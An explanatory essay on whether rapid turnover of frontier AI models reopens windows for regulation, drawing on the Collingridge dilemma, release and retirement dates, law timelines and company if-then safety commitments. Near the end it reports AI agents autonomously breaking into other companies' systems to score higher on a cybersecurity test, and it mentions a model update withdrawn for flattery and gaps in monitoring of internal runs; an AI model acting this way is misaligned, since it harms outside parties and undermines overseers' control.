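# Whether each new generation of AI models gives governments another chance to regulate

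## The argument for a recurring window, and the reply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and release new ones within months of the last. A new generation is a model, or family of models, that is clearly more capable than the developer's previous one, so minor updates do not count. Legislatures work more slowly, and a law written with one model in mind may take effect when that model already has successors.

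Some people are optimistic because, if another model is always on the way, governments always have another chance to set terms for it before anyone depends on it. Others think this turnover changes little, because the companies, data centres, engineers and sales channels stay in place when the model changes. They disagree about windows for governance, the periods in which a rule can still change a technology without unacceptable expense or disruption. This is a new version of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980.

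### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). Once the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

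Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Collingridge called this the "prediction horn" of the dilemma. Decades later everyone could see the harms but hardly anyone could do much about them, which is the "control horn".

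In between, the technology becomes entrenched, meaning that investment, habits, dependence and political support make it costly to change. Entrenchment is partly technical, because technologies come to rely on one another and changing one means changing many. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares the result to a train on a track. Entrenchment is also political, and Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses the constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue.

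Collingridge named further obstacles, and Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to skip them. Competitors race to perfect one design and stop looking at others. Experts defend the technology they work on. Projects with long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners build generously for forecast demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. The power stations are then hard to abandon, even as the appliances that use their electricity are replaced.

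Collingridge recommends choosing options that people can correct later, rather than relying on better forecasting, so that when a decision turns out wrong "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and corrected at little expense. Collingridge calls the expense of correction the control cost. When nobody can know that cost in advance, Collingridge advises choosing options with low fixed costs, and many small units over a few large ones. Eguiluz and colleagues see the European Union's AI Act as taking this approach. They point to its regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under official supervision and the authorities can halt a test that goes wrong.

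Croy has a good objection to the remedy. Correctability costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could judge how much to spend on monitoring it, so the remedy depends on some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's own view is that most technologies fall between the two extremes of the dilemma, and people can predict their consequences to a degree. It is unclear whether the electric car counted as new in 1990, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Collingridge offers no test for when a technology counts as new and, as Liebert and Schmidt note, is vague about what "early" and "late" mean.

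### The case for a recurring window

That vagueness matters a great deal for AI. If the clock starts again with each model, then every new model is a little like the electric car of 1990. Nobody depends on it yet, but it resembles its predecessors closely enough for people to predict a good deal about it.

1. Developers replace frontier models quickly.
2. Before its release, a new model has no users who depend on it.
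3. A government can attach a rule to the model by then.
4. Experience with the last model shows the government what to regulate.

If all four hold, each generation brings a window in which a government already knows what it would normally learn late, and regulating is still as easy as it normally is early on. Neither half of the dilemma would then apply.

No author appears to defend this argument in full, so one has to assemble it from writers who mostly use its parts for other purposes. Leicht (2024) comes closest in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, expecting further policy windows after the first but tying them to political attention rather than to model releases.

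The idea of acting before a model has users is common. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes the first wave of AI policy in Europe, the United States and Britain as an effort to make sure that products are not dangerous before companies deploy them widely. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, had an explicitly forward-looking threshold that covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), most supporters treated that number as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

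The best evidence for the claim that governments can learn about the next model from the last one is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which collects warnings from developers' own safety documents. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to do so soon. Google wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months might reach the company's critical level for assistance with cyberattacks. Both companies used tests on released models to forecast what unreleased ones could do, as the argument requires.

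SB 1047 also shows how such forecasts can go wrong. Legislators had learned from GPT-4 that danger grows with training computation, but that lesson was partly out of date within one generation. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which it had improved largely by training the model to reason at length before answering, not through a much larger training run. Whether o1 would have fallen under the bill is disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly would not have, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

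How much a government can learn from the last model probably depends on the kind of harm. Parson reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma less serious than it sounds. Regulators coped well with new technologies whose harms worked through familiar mechanisms. They did badly where the mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people changed their behaviour, or where the technology was diffuse and hard to define. Parson considers AI one of the diffuse technologies. By that standard, tests on one model should be better evidence of whether the next will help someone make a known pathogen than of how it will affect schools or jobs.

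Models that keep learning in use also complicate the idea of discrete generations. An article on Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, discusses such models. An audit before release would miss abilities that a model picked up later, for example in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory, and by then the model would already have users.

### The reply

The reply accepts that models turn over quickly. Its target is the assumption that the model was the entrenched part in the first place.

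1. A technology becomes costly to change because of what grows up around it: investment, habits, dependence and political support.
2. In frontier AI most of this has grown up around firms, computing power, staff, know-how and distribution channels, and little of it around any single model.
3. Firms keep these things when they replace a model. (What passes from one generation to the next in this way is the carry-over.)

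A new model therefore doesn't make it easier to change what carries over from the previous generation. Changing it may well get harder each time, since the previous generation brought in more money and more customers.

This argument, too, has to be pieced together. Its central observation comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who write that corporations are a "far older and more stable structure" than the models they produce, and that frontier companies will probably change far more slowly than their models. But they see this stability as an advantage, because they are asking what a law should apply to, and a stable firm is a good target. American regulators supervise banks and insurers largely as institutions because financial products change fast, whereas they approve drugs one at a time because drug development is slow and regular. The durability of firms means that a regulator can always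 find them, but also that they have had years to become resistant to regulation.

Collingridge's own example supports the reply. By the time the harms of the car were obvious, manufacturers had replaced the cars of 1908 many times over, but society still depended on cars. The internet is similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that its designers settled on protocols when the network served a small, trusted community. Researchers were documenting computer crime by 1976, and a graduate student's worm spread across the network in 1988. Yet the early conventions persisted, even though users have replaced their machines many times since.

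The car example also shows a limit of the reply. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road, but Parson points out that they later started cleaning them up. They changed exhaust emissions without ending the dependence on driving. Replacing a product quickly may therefore reopen some decisions while leaving others as hard to change as before.

### Three things a government might want to change

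It helps to ask what the window is supposed to be a window for.

One possibility is the safeguards on the next model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, for example, it reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. Anthropic was following an if-then commitment rather than a law. Such a commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model has a stated capability. The recurring-window argument is most plausible here, because the safeguards are new with each model and the developer can change them before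 anyone relies on them.

A government might instead want to change how firms guard technical secrets, screen staff or use their own models internally. A duty to check employees for the risk of sabotage, for example, would not depend on the properties of any model and would apply even when no model is near release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such duties might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. This is entity-based regulation, in which features of the company trigger the rules. A new generation of models makes such a rule neither easier nor harder to impose, except perhaps by drawing attention to the subject.

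The most ambitious aim is to decide whether such models are built at all, or by whom. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, cite a proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the US government should eventually forbid private companies to work on the most transformative systems and run its own project instead. A government that tried this would have to confront the carry-over directly, because the firms would still have their money, machines, staff and customers. The upcoming release of a new model would not help the government much.

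### Closing windows and open options

Published warnings about a closing window refer to different items on this list. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) means governments' ability to restrain AI development at all, for instance by banning training runs above a set amount of computation. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations has a broader and less drastic meaning: the chance to lay down basic institutions and safety standards, which it sees "rapidly narrowing" as capabilities advance and deployment speeds up. The Centre also worries that a premature law can lock institutions into a course that no longer suits the technology. The AI Act, for example, took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend.

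Several authors see the pace of AI development as a problem for regulators, contrary to the recurring-window argument. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen (2026) counts rapid iteration among the features of AI that make the dilemma worse. *The Moral Check* (2026) describes shrinking intervals between breakthrough and commercial release that leave slower institutions behind. This view and the recurring-window argument can both be right, because fast turnover gives regulators more occasions to act but less time to prepare for each. Which effect matters more depends on whether a rule is ready when the model arrives.

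For Winter and Bullock, keeping options open means avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate later, through reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, testing expertise and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, they write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Keeping options open sounds like Collingridge's advice, but he wanted technologies that remain easy to change, whereas Winter and Bullock want a state that is able to change them. Even a skilled regulator would still face the control problem in Collingridge's dilemma if the industry had become too hard to change.

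Leicht also favours building institutions first, but expects the windows to recur. In Leicht's view, the first opened when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and safety advocates used it to push for binding rules on systems that did not yet exist. Such rules impose burdens immediately but bring benefits later, if at all, and warnings that do not come true make the next warning harder to believe. The next window may also be harder to use, because the campaign over SB 1047 brought together opponents who will not need time to organise again. Leicht advised waiting until risks became more tangible, but concedes that the case for waiting is weaker if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, with no smaller warning beforehand.

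## How fast models are replaced, and how long rules take to make

The recurring-window argument depends on developers replacing frontier models quickly, and they do. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and about a dozen more leading models over the next 44 months. Most of the OpenAI dates below come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a page that tracks software releases and retirements, and from OpenAI's *Changelog*. The site keeps a similar record for Anthropic.

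| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | Claude 1 (March), Claude 2 (July) | Gemini 1.0 (December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (preview in September, full version in December) | Claude 3 Opus (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (preview in February) |
| 2025 | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude Opus 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
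| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Opus 4.7 (April), Claude Fable 5 (June), Claude Fable 5.1 (September), Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), Gemini 4 Argon (by November) |

The gaps between model releases have shrunk. OpenAI's averaged nearly six months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a little over two months from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic took eight months to go from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. In 2026 it went from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 in five months, with another release in between. Google released Gemini 3 Pro five months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after that.

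Not all of these are new generations, and version numbers aren't enough to tell which ones are. Counting only whole-number versions, OpenAI has released two new generations since GPT-4, after gaps of 29 and 13 months, but that count leaves out o1 and the shift to models that reason at length. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but it would make little sense to call each adjustment a generation.

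Another way to count is to include only models that set a record. *WeirdML Time Horizons* lists ten successive record-holders on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about one every three and a half months. The list mixes several companies, so any one company's records are further apart, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both sped up since. Four months is a fair estimate of how long one developer's generation lasts in 2026, though it may be slightly low.

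Models also improve a great deal from one release to the next. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates from METR (2026) were slower, with a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023.

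The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

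Testers already struggle to keep up with new models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases because it has limited capacity. Its list of recent models without a published time horizon includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026.

### How long old models stay in use

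Developers keep an old model running for some time after releasing a new one, then retire it, and software that still calls it stops working. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4 lasted just under 13 months and Claude Opus 4.1 exactly 12. OpenAI kept GPT-4 available for 43 months but will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Google's *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of its retirement schedule, set the earliest shutdown dates for several Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models at about a year after release.

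Preview versions and resold models can be withdrawn much sooner. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, about four months after its release, according to ModelsLab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Shutdown* (2026). GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from its coding assistant, Copilot, when both were about six months old. T-Systems, a German IT company that resells access to models, listed 30 November 2026 as the final date for Claude Opus 5 in *Scheduled for Retirement*, four months after Anthropic released the model.

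Developers retire old models for their own reasons. Anthropic says it retires them to free capacity for new ones, and it gives customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. A government that wanted an old model withdrawn would therefore be asking developers to do something they already do several times a year.

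Retiring a model doesn't always end its use, though. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their own cloud platforms, some of which follow separate retirement schedules, and OpenAI may sell customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. The biggest exception is models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped offering them.

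It is harder to tell how many customers leave a model before it is retired. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), by the economist Andrey Fradkin, uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many companies' models. Use of a new model rose quickly and levelled off within weeks. But some releases mainly brought in new use while others mainly displaced rival models, and many applications used several models at once, so rapid uptake of a new model doesn't prove that customers have left the old one. OpenRouter's customers probably also find switching easier than most, since switching is much of what the service offers.

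If a law exempted legacy models, those already in use when it took effect, the size of the gap would depend on how quickly people stopped using them. Suppose that use of these models halves every h months, so that the fraction left after t months is 2^(-t/h). With a halving time of three months, about 6% of the original use would remain after a year. With a halving time of six months, 25% would remain. Retirement at 12 to 16 months would then end most of the remaining use, except for downloaded copies.

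The formula treats all use alike, which is optimistic, because the last 6% might include software that nobody maintains or people who prefer the old model.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users resisting a switch to a newer model. It had been the standard model in ChatGPT for over a year when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app on 7 August 2025. Users protested at once. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o, and others described losing a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and he later promised plenty of notice before removing it again.

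OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that only 0.1% of daily users still relied on GPT-4o and most use had shifted to GPT-5.2, then seven weeks old. OpenAI also closed software developers' access to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in February 2026, but will shut down the remaining dated versions on 14 January 2027, 32 months after the model first appeared.

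If nearly all ChatGPT users were using GPT-4o just before GPT-5 launched, a fall to 0.1% in under six months would mean that use halved about every two and a half weeks. This is far faster than in the illustrative calculation, but it is weak evidence of what customers wanted, because OpenAI had moved everyone to GPT-5 by default and only paying subscribers could move back. The remaining 0.1% was still probably hundreds of thousands of people.

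A single model can become somewhat entrenched. Users had built habits around GPT-4o, depended on it and campaigned to keep it. Their pressure forced OpenAI, one of the most powerful companies in the industry, to reverse itself, and then delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by six months. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that users resisted the model's retirement because it catered to their preferences so well.

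If the critic is right, the users were defending behaviour that a regulator might want to change. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. A government that banned such behaviour in a model with no users yet would face no campaign of this kind. That supports the recurring-window argument's second premise, that nobody depends on a new model. But GPT-4o built up its following in about 15 months, which suggests that the period without dependents is short.

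Anthropic has faced the same problem on a smaller scale. It retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 despite recognizing that retiring models has drawbacks. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the loss to users who value particular models as one of them.

### How long the laws took

Four attempts to regulate frontier developers give a sense of legislative speed.

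| Law | Proposed | Outcome | Months from proposal to legal force for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | about 51 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Governor's veto, September 2024 | never |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | In force from January 2027 | about 22 |

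The figure for the AI Act depends on which start and end dates are used. The European Commission's original proposal predated ChatGPT by a year and a half and contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added those during the negotiations, so counting from the proposal overstates how long the EU took to write rules for these models. But the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, and developers have until August 2027 to make their older models comply.

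SB 53's main transparency duties for frontier developers took effect even faster than the table suggests. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 but added those duties only in July, and they became binding less than six months later. But California had already debated frontier regulation when it considered SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction, the state took 23 months to get a frontier law into force.

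New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and the final version gave developers another year to prepare. Companies need time to comply, but new models keep coming out during that time.

Two years is thus a reasonable assumption for an American state that starts from nothing, and four years or more for the EU.

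### What turnover does to a law

In a second hypothetical example, a developer releases a new generation every 4 months and a law takes 24 months from proposal to legal force, so six generations come out before the law takes effect. At OpenAI's actual pace since GPT-5, the number would be about eleven, counting every leading release as a generation.

On the optimistic reading, this hardly matters, because the unregulated models will soon be gone. The RAISE Act's timeline supports this. When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, the leading models included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The companies have since retired both. Even GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the legislature passed the bill, will shut down three weeks before the Act takes effect. The dated versions of GPT-4o will remain available for the Act's first two weeks.

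The same dates equally support the pessimistic reading. GPT-5 was once OpenAI's leading model, and New York's law will never have covered it. Retiring an unregulated model stops it from causing further harm but does nothing about the harm it has already caused, and its replacement is also unregulated until the law takes effect. If something goes badly wrong in the fourth of the six generations, a law that first covers the seventh will come too late to prevent it.

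Legislators' knowledge also goes out of date. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in the 24 months between a rule's proposal and its gaining legal force, or about elevenfold at the older rate of doubling every seven months. In either case, legislators would be writing rules for models much more capable than any they had seen. This weakens the fourth premise of the recurring-window argument, that experience with the last model shows the government what to regulate, more than it weakens the claim that the old models disappear.

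The seriousness of the delay depends mostly on whether the law covers a particular model or any model that meets a condition. If a legislature wrote a law for each new model, the figures above imply that each law would arrive 24 months after its model. OpenAI and Anthropic now often retire models after 12 to 16 months, so most of these laws would apply to models the developer no longer offered. Working faster would help only if the legislature could finish within a few months.

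A standing conditional rule applies to any model, present or future, that meets a stated condition, such as an amount of training computation or a dangerous capability. The legislature still needs 24 months to make the rule. Once in force, it covers each new model from the day of release, or earlier if it also governs development, so the legislature does not need to pass a new law for each generation. In the illustrative example, the developer releases 30 generations over ten years, and the rule covers all but the first six.

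The AI Act is an example of this advantage. It was the slowest of the four to reach frontier developers, but its text was final more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, five days before the release, so it covered GPT-5 from the start. New York's law took less than half as long but never covered GPT-5.

However, a standing rule avoids repeating the delay only if its condition keeps covering the right models. Ball doubts that conditions based on the model can do this for long. A fixed threshold that covers only the frontier today will later cover a much wider range of models, including those of smaller companies that may be unable to comply. It can also miss models it should cover, as SB 1047's threshold would probably have missed o1-mini. Each time the threshold covers too much or too little, someone has to revise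 the rule, which brings back part of the delay.

If a condition in a rule works for 24 months and amending it takes another 12, the rule works properly two-thirds of the time. If officials can revise the condition in three months without returning to the legislature, the rule works almost 90% of the time. Over a long period, how quickly a rule can be revised may therefore matter more than how quickly the original law was passed.

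Four months is too short for a legislature to study a new model and pass a law before the next one arrives. It may be long enough for an official to test the model against a condition in a standing rule, or to adjust that condition. On these figures, each generation gives governments another chance to apply any rule they made some years earlier.

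## If-then commitments and what they did when the next models arrived

AI companies wrote standing conditional rules for themselves before any government had such rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. By early 2026, twelve companies had similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI.

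These policies rest on if-then commitments. A company can adopt one in less than two years and amend it as soon as it proves wrong for a new model, so these commitments should be the rules most likely to be ready when the next model arrives.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments with METR in 2023, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

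The developer first chooses a capability that would call for stricter safeguards. Karnofsky's threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, some money and a few months to spend, but no special expertise.

The developer then has to test for this capability. An ideal experiment would have some novices try to make the weapon with the model's help and others without it, and compare their success rates. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similarly hard laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. A human expert can play the part of a future model, which shows where advice helps most. The most common method is to ask the model questions about biology and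 chemistry.

Question sets are most useful while models still fail them, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well might be on either side of it.

Even a good test can miss a capability, because users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. The developer therefore leaves a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

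The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the relevant capability doubles every d months, the developer tests every t months, and the safeguards take s months to build. A model that falls just short of triggering this work at one test could improve by a factor of 2^((t+s)/d) before the safeguards are ready, so the buffer has to be at least that large. If tests are six months apart and the safeguards take six months to build, the factor is about ten at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and a little over three at the older doubling time of seven months. Nobody has a scale like METR's for advice on weapons, so these figures only illustrate how much a faster pace enlarges the buffer.

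Once a model has the capability, the "then" part of Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make it up. A developer that can't do both must not release or even keep the model until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

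People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can accept the same commitment, because they only have to agree on what should happen if it does. Someone who thinks it is a year away expects strict safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require some tests and little else. This answers part of Leicht's complaint about the immediate burdens of early safety rules.

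The compromise works only if the tests can show which side of the threshold a model is on, though. If they can't, a cautious developer will apply the safeguards to models that don't need them, and the sceptic will have to accept much more than testing. The two sides also have to agree that the safeguards are worthwhile once the capability exists, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of the example. Karnofsky also thinks that harms which build up through many small incidents may be too hard to specify in advance, as the method requires, and that it may be better to notice them and react.

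### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it was harder to specify safeguards for models "still several generations away". That was sensible, since language models were essentially chat programs when Anthropic wrote the policy, and by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. But it also means the first company to write rules for future models could specify them in detail only about one level ahead.

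In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance in the policy's first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The policy also called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but in one domain Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish that buffer, and it admitted that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. On the formula above, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, that change alone would require a buffer almost 1.8 times as large.

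ASL-3 worked much as Karnofsky's example suggests it should. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for the safeguards, which included classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, a model that hadn't existed when Anthropic wrote the policy and that nobody yet depended on. Anthropic says that the commitment pushed it to build better filters, and that it could afford them. But that same month it narrowed the security standard, which no longer covered protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The earlier standard had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both.

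On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped its implied promise to pause. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 omits this language and specifies safeguards only for the next capability level.

Part of Anthropic's explanation was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

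Because a new generation arrives every four months or so, most serious laboratory trials will end up describing a superseded model. Such a trial is still useful if it shows that the old model is dangerous, because its more capable successor probably is too. But a reassuring result is weak evidence about the successor, and a developer needs reassuring evidence to release a model without stricter safeguards.

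When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger, but found the US government more interested in competitiveness and growth. It also thought that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

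Williams and Freund describe two further parts of Anthropic's reasoning. If it paused while competitors kept going, less responsible companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund's own first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative". Without the promise to pause, they think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown outsiders that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that admits a high risk while justifying release won't have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic should press harder for regulation if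 it believes the problem is collective. They also say it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum investment in safety or board approval before releasing very capable models.

Williams and Freund became more positive after looking more closely. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards at similar cost. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including on some models it uses only internally. Above all, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. They had already thought a pause unlikely, partly because of an escape clause. The policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones.

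They are probably right about honesty, but they concede a great deal. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, the policy that many other companies had copied lacked the step that gives an if-then commitment its force. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had written in the 2024 primer that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

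### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework came under pressure a few months later, over cybersecurity. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High", the level below, in February 2026, and by August it was testing one that might be Critical.

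| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Paused some frontier training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company's systems |
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work with it that fell short of new security rules | New tests of Astra |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned training run was on hold | The break-in, the tests of Astra and a need for more evidence of alignment |
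| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had failed safety and alignment tests |

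The first pause followed a security incident, not a model reaching a capability threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical.

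OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company hadn't been monitoring all of its own training runs and tests in which models used tools. Its framework had protected the public from misuse of a finished model more than it had protected anyone from the company's own experiments.

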